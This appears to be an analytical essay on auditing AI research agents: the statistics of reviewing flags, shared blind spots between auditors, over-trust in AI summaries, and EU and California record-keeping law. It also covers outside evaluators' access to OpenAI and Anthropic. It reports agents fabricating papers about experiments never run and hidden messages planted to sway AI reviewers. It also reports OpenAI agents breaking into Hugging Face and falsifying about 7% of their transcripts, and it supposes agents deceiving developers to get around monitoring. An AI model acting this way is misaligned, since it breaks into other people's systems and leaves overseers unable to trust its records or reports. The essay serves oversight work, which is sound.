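| Share of projects that are bad | Catches 78%, wrongly flags 30% | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% |
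|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 72% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 22% | 47% | 90% |
| 1% | 3% | 7.5% | 45% |

When bad projects are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of flags far more than catching a few more bad projects does. If 1% of projects are bad, only 9% of the flags from the review in the third column would be correct, even if it caught every bad project instead of 80% of them.

The value of $p$ depends on the problem. Contamination can be common. In *PostTrainBench*, the AI judge flagged one in seven of Opus 4.6's runs for it. If one in seven runs is contaminated, and a review catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, 57% of its flags will be right. Deliberate sabotage seems to be much rarer, so a reviewer should investigate further after a sabotage flag, and should not punish or retrain an agent because of one flag.

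False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If a person needs 90 minutes to check each flagged project, checking 107 of them takes about 160 hours, or 20 hours for each bad project found.

### Two auditors with the same blind spot

A second AI auditor could reduce the false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and checks only the 107 flagged projects. If the two auditors' mistakes are unrelated, the second will confirm about 6.4 of the 8 bad projects and 9.9 of the 99 sound ones. About 39% of the confirmed flags will be right, and a person can check all 16 or so in about 24 hours. However, the second auditor will wrongly clear about 1.6 bad projects that the first one caught.

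If the second auditor is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, it will confirm all 107 flags, but still only 7.5% of them will be right. Someone who didn't know about the shared mistakes might find the flags more convincing because both auditors agreed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents that share a model or training data should not count as independent confirmation.

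An AI auditor can also make the same mistakes as the agent it audits. For example, an auditor built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max might trust the "train" label that misled that agent in *PostTrainBench*. A simple program that compares the training file with the test questions would not depend on the label.

A laboratory can measure how far two auditors' mistakes overlap by giving both the same projects with planted faults. If each misses 20% of the faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault about 4% of the time. If the real figure is 15%, using both auditors catches 85% of the faults, only slightly more than the 80% that one catches alone. Models from different developers will probably share fewer mistakes than models from the same developer, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

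The agent's own writing can also mislead an auditor. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some of these reviewers raised concerns about the papers' integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Luo and colleagues note that human researchers have hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers, and suspect that AI scientists could learn similar tricks. An AI auditor should therefore examine the code and raw results before reading the agent's explanation of them. If the auditor raises a serious concern, a person should review the project, even if the auditor's overall verdict is favourable.

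### Trusting the summary

A person who reviews a large project will probably start with an AI-written summary. According to Scientific American, a paper in *Nature* warns that people tend to see machines as highly authoritative and trustworthy, and that this could cause serious problems in research. A summary that lists no problems is especially easy to accept, because the reviewer can check it only by opening the records it was supposed to save them from reading.

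AI help doesn't always improve on people working alone. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams assess whether published results in quantitative social science were reproducible. Teams with AI help did better than AI-led teams but no better than teams without AI. AI working alone reproduced 37% of results. The study used general-purpose models rather than audit agents with structured records, so its finding doesn't contradict the one from DiscoveryAgent. But it is a good reason to test an audit tool with its intended users before relying on it.

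Reviewers with a heavy workload are more tempted to rely on the summary. Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of peer review in which authors choose between exploring a question and writing whatever reviewers are likely to accept, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial checking. In the version they examine most closely, papers written to be accepted add to the reviewers' workload, so superficial checking saves reviewers more time, which in turn rewards authors for writing more of these papers. The community can get stuck in this state even if most of its members would prefer another. The model uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that this can happen but not how likely it is. A laboratory whose agents produce more work each month could get stuck in the same way if it kept the number of reviewers fixed.

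Some simple rules can reduce misplaced trust. The reviewer can write down her first impression before she opens the summary. Every statement in the summary should link to the file or log line behind it, and she should open a few of these each time. She should also challenge the auditor's findings. In the DiscoveryAgent study, one audit agent reported a statistical error but withdrew the finding after the reviewer pointed to a figure that suggested otherwise. A laboratory can measure over-trust directly by occasionally putting a wrong finding into a summary and counting how often reviewers accept it, as long as reviewers know about this practice and the laboratory corrects the finding afterwards.

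### Dividing the work

Simple programs should check every run. They can compare hashes with the approved plan, add up the GPU-hours, confirm that jobs finished, and search the training files for test questions. These checks take little computing time, and neither fatigue nor a plausible excuse affects their results. However, they can only find problems that someone has written a check for.

AI auditors can then read the code, trace and report of every project, check the report claim by claim, and sort the projects by how suspicious they look. This sorting is only triage, because the error rates above are too high for it to be the final verdict. A laboratory should use at least two AI auditors from different developers and send their disagreements to a person. Liu and colleagues propose a similar system for conferences, in which AI agents with separate tasks would assemble the evidence and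 list their disagreements. People would settle the important disagreements and inspect a random sample of the cases that looked uncontroversial.

People do the rest. *Automating the practice of science* describes a "paradox of automation" in which people step in less often in a highly automated system that can still make mistakes, but what they do is more critical.

Suppose the reviewers have 80 hours a month for 1,000 projects. At 90 minutes per project, they can review 53. They might use 16 of these reviews for projects that both auditors flagged, 30 for a random sample of the others, and seven for the projects with the most important results.

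The random sample tests the triage. If 10% of the projects the auditors passed were bad, a sample of 30 would include at least one bad project 96% of the time. If the reviewers recognised only half of the bad projects in the sample, they would still find one 79% of the time. A sample this small can't reliably find very rare faults. The reviewers should choose the sample after the work is finished and in a way that no agent can predict, so that an agent can't behave better on the projects they will read.

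Important results deserve a review even if nothing looks wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that a project is bad after triage, $d$ the chance that a person would find the fault, $L$ the number of hours of work that an undetected fault would waste, and $c$ the number of hours the review takes. The review is worth doing if

$$p\,d\,L>c.$$

Suppose a person takes 90 minutes to review a project and finds half of the faults. If two independent auditors have flagged the project, the probability $p$ that it is bad is 39%, and the review is worthwhile if a fault would waste more than about eight hours. If only one auditor has flagged it, $p$ is 7.5% and the threshold is 40 hours. If one auditor has passed the project, $p$ is about 0.2%, since 2 of the 893 unflagged projects are bad, and the threshold is about 1,300 hours.

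An undetected fault in a single experiment would rarely waste that much time. But it might if the fault is in a dataset that hundreds of later runs will use, or in a checkpoint that many other models will be trained from. For a safety test that determines whether a company releases a model, the harm from an undetected fault is hard to express in hours, and a person should examine the records every time.

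## What do current standards and laws require, and who gets to see the records?

A reviewer can examine a project's records only if someone kept them and will let her see them. Conferences, lawmakers and AI companies all have rules on keeping and sharing records, but most of these rules cover papers or finished models, not individual runs.

### Checklists and badges

The NeurIPS conference started a reproducibility programme in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021) describe its three parts in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*: a policy encouraging authors to submit code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist for authors. About three quarters of that year's accepted papers came with code, up from under half the year before. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the programme may not account for the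 whole increase.

Authors now attach the checklist to the paper, and the organisers reject papers without it. They answer yes, no or not applicable to about 15 questions and briefly justify each answer. The guidance on computing resources is the most useful part for auditing agents. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. In the version of the invented case where the agent reported the best of 20 runs, an honest answer would show that the project took 9 GPU-hours and the reported run only 0.45.

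All these answers are self-declared. Reviewers can consider them, but nobody has to run the code. An author can truthfully answer that the code is public even if it doesn't produce the paper's numbers. In their audit, Iversen and colleagues found few NeurIPS papers with code for every result they traced.

Some conferences go further and award badges after someone has looked at the files. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that runs many computer science conferences, has five such badges.

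| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors put their files in a public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | A reviewer found the files documented, complete and able to run |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The files are also good enough for others to build on |
| Results Reproduced | Another team got the main results with the authors' files |
| Results Replicated | Another team got the main results without the authors' files |

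ACM awards its "Artifacts Available" badge without testing the files. An experiment could still earn "Results Reproduced" even if its model was trained on the test questions. ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so readers have to check the date of an older badge to know which meaning applies.

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's one successful paper, was for papers with an AI system as the main author. It added a form on which authors rate the AI's share of the work on the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing, using a four-step scale from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. Authors also describe the limitations they noticed in the AI. In the invented case, readers would learn from this form that an agent ran the experiments, but not that there were 19 other runs.

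### What the builders of research agents release

An August 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues shows what a reviewer can get when no conference requires it. They searched for work published between 2023 and June 2026, added a few older systems for comparison, and read the full text of papers on 24 runnable systems.

| What the developers released or disclosed | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---:|
| At least one point where a human steps in | 21 (88%) |
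| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported results | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| A method for checking whether the findings are new | 9 (38%) |

The 38% for seeds or traces is based on a lenient test, because a system counts if its developers released either one. ResearchAgent, a system that proposes research ideas, is among the nine that count, although its developers released seeds but no traces.

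The figures for released files are more reliable than the others. When a second person coded ten of the systems, the two coders agreed 90% of the time on released files but only 60% on the selection of results. The second coder read only the abstracts, which may explain much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems with working public code.

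Better records are possible. Ding and colleagues point to Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast in the 2000s. Adam belonged to a line of systems that logged hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form. Those systems worked on narrower problems, so it was easier to decide in advance what to log.

The survey includes a checklist for reviewers of research agents. Each item pairs something the developers should disclose with the failure it helps to expose and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. For example, disclosing the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them guards against reporting a lucky run. The checklist improves on a yes-or-no form because a reviewer can ask for a particular file instead of accepting a "yes". It is not binding unless conferences or funders adopt it.

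### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to keep technical documentation up to date. They must give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. An annex lists the required contents, which include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, the amount of computing used, and the training time. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

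Stricter duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. These developers must also evaluate the models, document their attempts to make them misbehave, and track and report serious incidents.

A 2025 code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to keep the documentation, including old versions, for ten years after the model goes on the market, and to protect it from unintended changes. They also agree to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. For models with systemic risk, they send the AI Office a report with random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. These samples give officials some of the raw evidence, but far less than a full set of traces would.

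The documentation describes the model as a whole, so a company can report the total computing used and give a fair account of its training method without listing every run, which agent launched it or who approved it. The Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an agent that trains models in a laboratory would not normally count as high-risk.

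### Does the EU law cover internal tests?

Research agents do much of their work before a model is released, when the Act may not apply. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' internal tests.

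There are good arguments against reading the exemption so broadly. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to assess development risks would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't include testing in real-world conditions. And because it covers only the period before release, it is harder to apply when the agent being tested runs on a model that customers already use.

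The case for applying the exemption is strongest when an experiment stays inside the laboratory and uses a model that nobody outside can access, and weaker if the agent's actions affect other people's computers. If the exemption is read broadly, the AI Office might have no right to see the records of an agent's experiments until the resulting model goes on sale. By then, the company may have deleted the checkpoints and traces.

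### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

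The law lets a company redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator who later gets legal access can compare the published and unredacted versions.

A research agent's deception of its developer to get around monitoring could count as a "critical safety incident", which the company must normally report within 15 days. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so an agent quietly spoiling a chemistry experiment would not qualify.

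| Rule | What the company documents | How long it keeps this | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Training, data, computing and evaluations | Ten years after release, under the code | The AI Office; national authorities under the Act |
| EU code on serious incidents | What happened and how the company responded | At least five years | The AI Office |
| SB 53, published documents | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Five years for anything redacted | The public, apart from redactions |
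| SB 53, internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Not specified | The Office of Emergency Services |

None of these rules would require anyone to keep a run record for the fine-tuning of B. California's threshold is about 14 million times the computing that the job used. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Thousands of small runs by agents can shape a large model that the laws do cover, but the laws let the company describe those runs in a few paragraphs.

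### Six days with the transcripts

For now, outsiders see detailed records mainly when a company invites them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and OpenAI then let outside investigators examine the agents' records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

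The investigators had seven questions to answer, mainly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The first visit, at the end of July, lasted two days. METR then asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited the team back for two days to clarify this and run more experiments. The team's second report noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August, bringing the total to six days, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

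An auditor who works from transcripts the company selected can't tell what the missing ones contain. Here the company was willing to fill the gaps. The return visits also let the team correct a mistake, since it learned only on the third visit that a recurring term it had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. If the platform had kept a complete list of agent sessions, the team could have seen more easily from the start what was missing.

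The final set held about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have less than seven minutes for each transcript. METR therefore left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable". It also acknowledges that the datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated, which is a strong practical reason for the platform to keep logs that agents can't alter.

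OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but had agreed at the outset to let METR describe the scope and terms of its work. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement is much better than no disclosure. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The private version had more than a hundred, so the public version paraphrases some of them, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets.

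METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows a weakness of audits that companies can decline to repeat.

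Finding the cause of such behaviour would require more access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Retraining models without certain data would also help, by showing whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining could be very expensive, but it is the only one of these methods that tests a cause directly.

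### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which evaluators worked within the safeguards of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In September 2026, leading AI companies went further and committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

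The argument for such access is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that they can depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from more access, but the argument is sound. For example, testing the final checkpoint would not reveal that an agent had made unapproved changes to the training data, unless those changes had a visible effect.

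Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

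Two reports on Anthropic that METR published three weeks later show how these terms work in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

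The public can check little of this. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's staff could trace claims back to evidence that outsiders cannot see, so provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to their evidence, depends on who is reading.

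The other report is better evidence that METR can publish things Anthropic might not like. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. They agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

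### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records |
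| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

Of the four, METR's agreement comes closest to an audit of a training run. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed limits, and can compare checkpoints from different stages of training with what the company's monitors recorded at the time. Goodfire's work is less like an audit because it mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

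Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

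This last rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but good records would make it unnecessary for many claims. If an engineer says that someone skipped an approval, Apollo can look for the entry in OpenAI's approval log. If OpenAI kept no log, Apollo may have only the engineer's word and be able to publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm the claim.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which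 has authority over the company.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects to the narrow scopes and the restrictions on talking to staff, and notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

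The criticism is fair when access is compared with what was promised, but for checking an experiment, access to checkpoints and training records is more useful than access to Slack, as long as the records are complete. Messages are most useful for finding out that a record is missing. For example, an engineer's complaint about a strange training run could lead an assessor to a run that nobody had listed.

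### Secrecy, security and cost

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A run record consists largely of compute and training information, so the records that reviewers need most are ones that a company would especially want to keep private.

Letting a few outsiders read the records on the premises is a reasonable compromise, but the public still has to trust the outsiders. The evaluator could make this easier by publishing a hash of the full report on the day it releases the redacted one. A court or regulator that later obtained the full report could then use the hash to check that it had not been changed. This would take almost no effort, but none of the published terms described here mentions it.

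The timing of publication raises a similar problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but less sense for a finding that an agent trained on test questions, because waiting protects nobody and people may be relying on the score in the meantime.

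Security is a stronger reason to limit access. Each additional person with access to a model's weights makes a leak more likely, and a company can't recall weights once they leak. But most audits don't require an evaluator to copy anything off the company's machines. She can read logs, compare hashes and repeat segments of training there, and the company can log what she does.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo's pilot will take up to two person-years. Companies of this size can easily supply that much labour, but few people have the necessary skills. In the EconoTimes report, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Better records would reduce the work, since an evaluator with a complete registry and lineage graph doesn't need to spend her first visit working out which data she has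 been given.

Voluntary access is worth having because it has produced findings that the public would not otherwise have. Its main defect is that the company chooses the assessors, approves the scope and can end the arrangement. The EU's AI Office has stronger formal powers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary, but it can't obtain traces that no one kept. A rule requiring companies to keep agents' traces and run records for a fixed period would not by itself disclose any secrets, and investigators could then request those records after an incident. Storage would be the main expense, but a company could limit it by keeping all the logs and only selected checkpoints.
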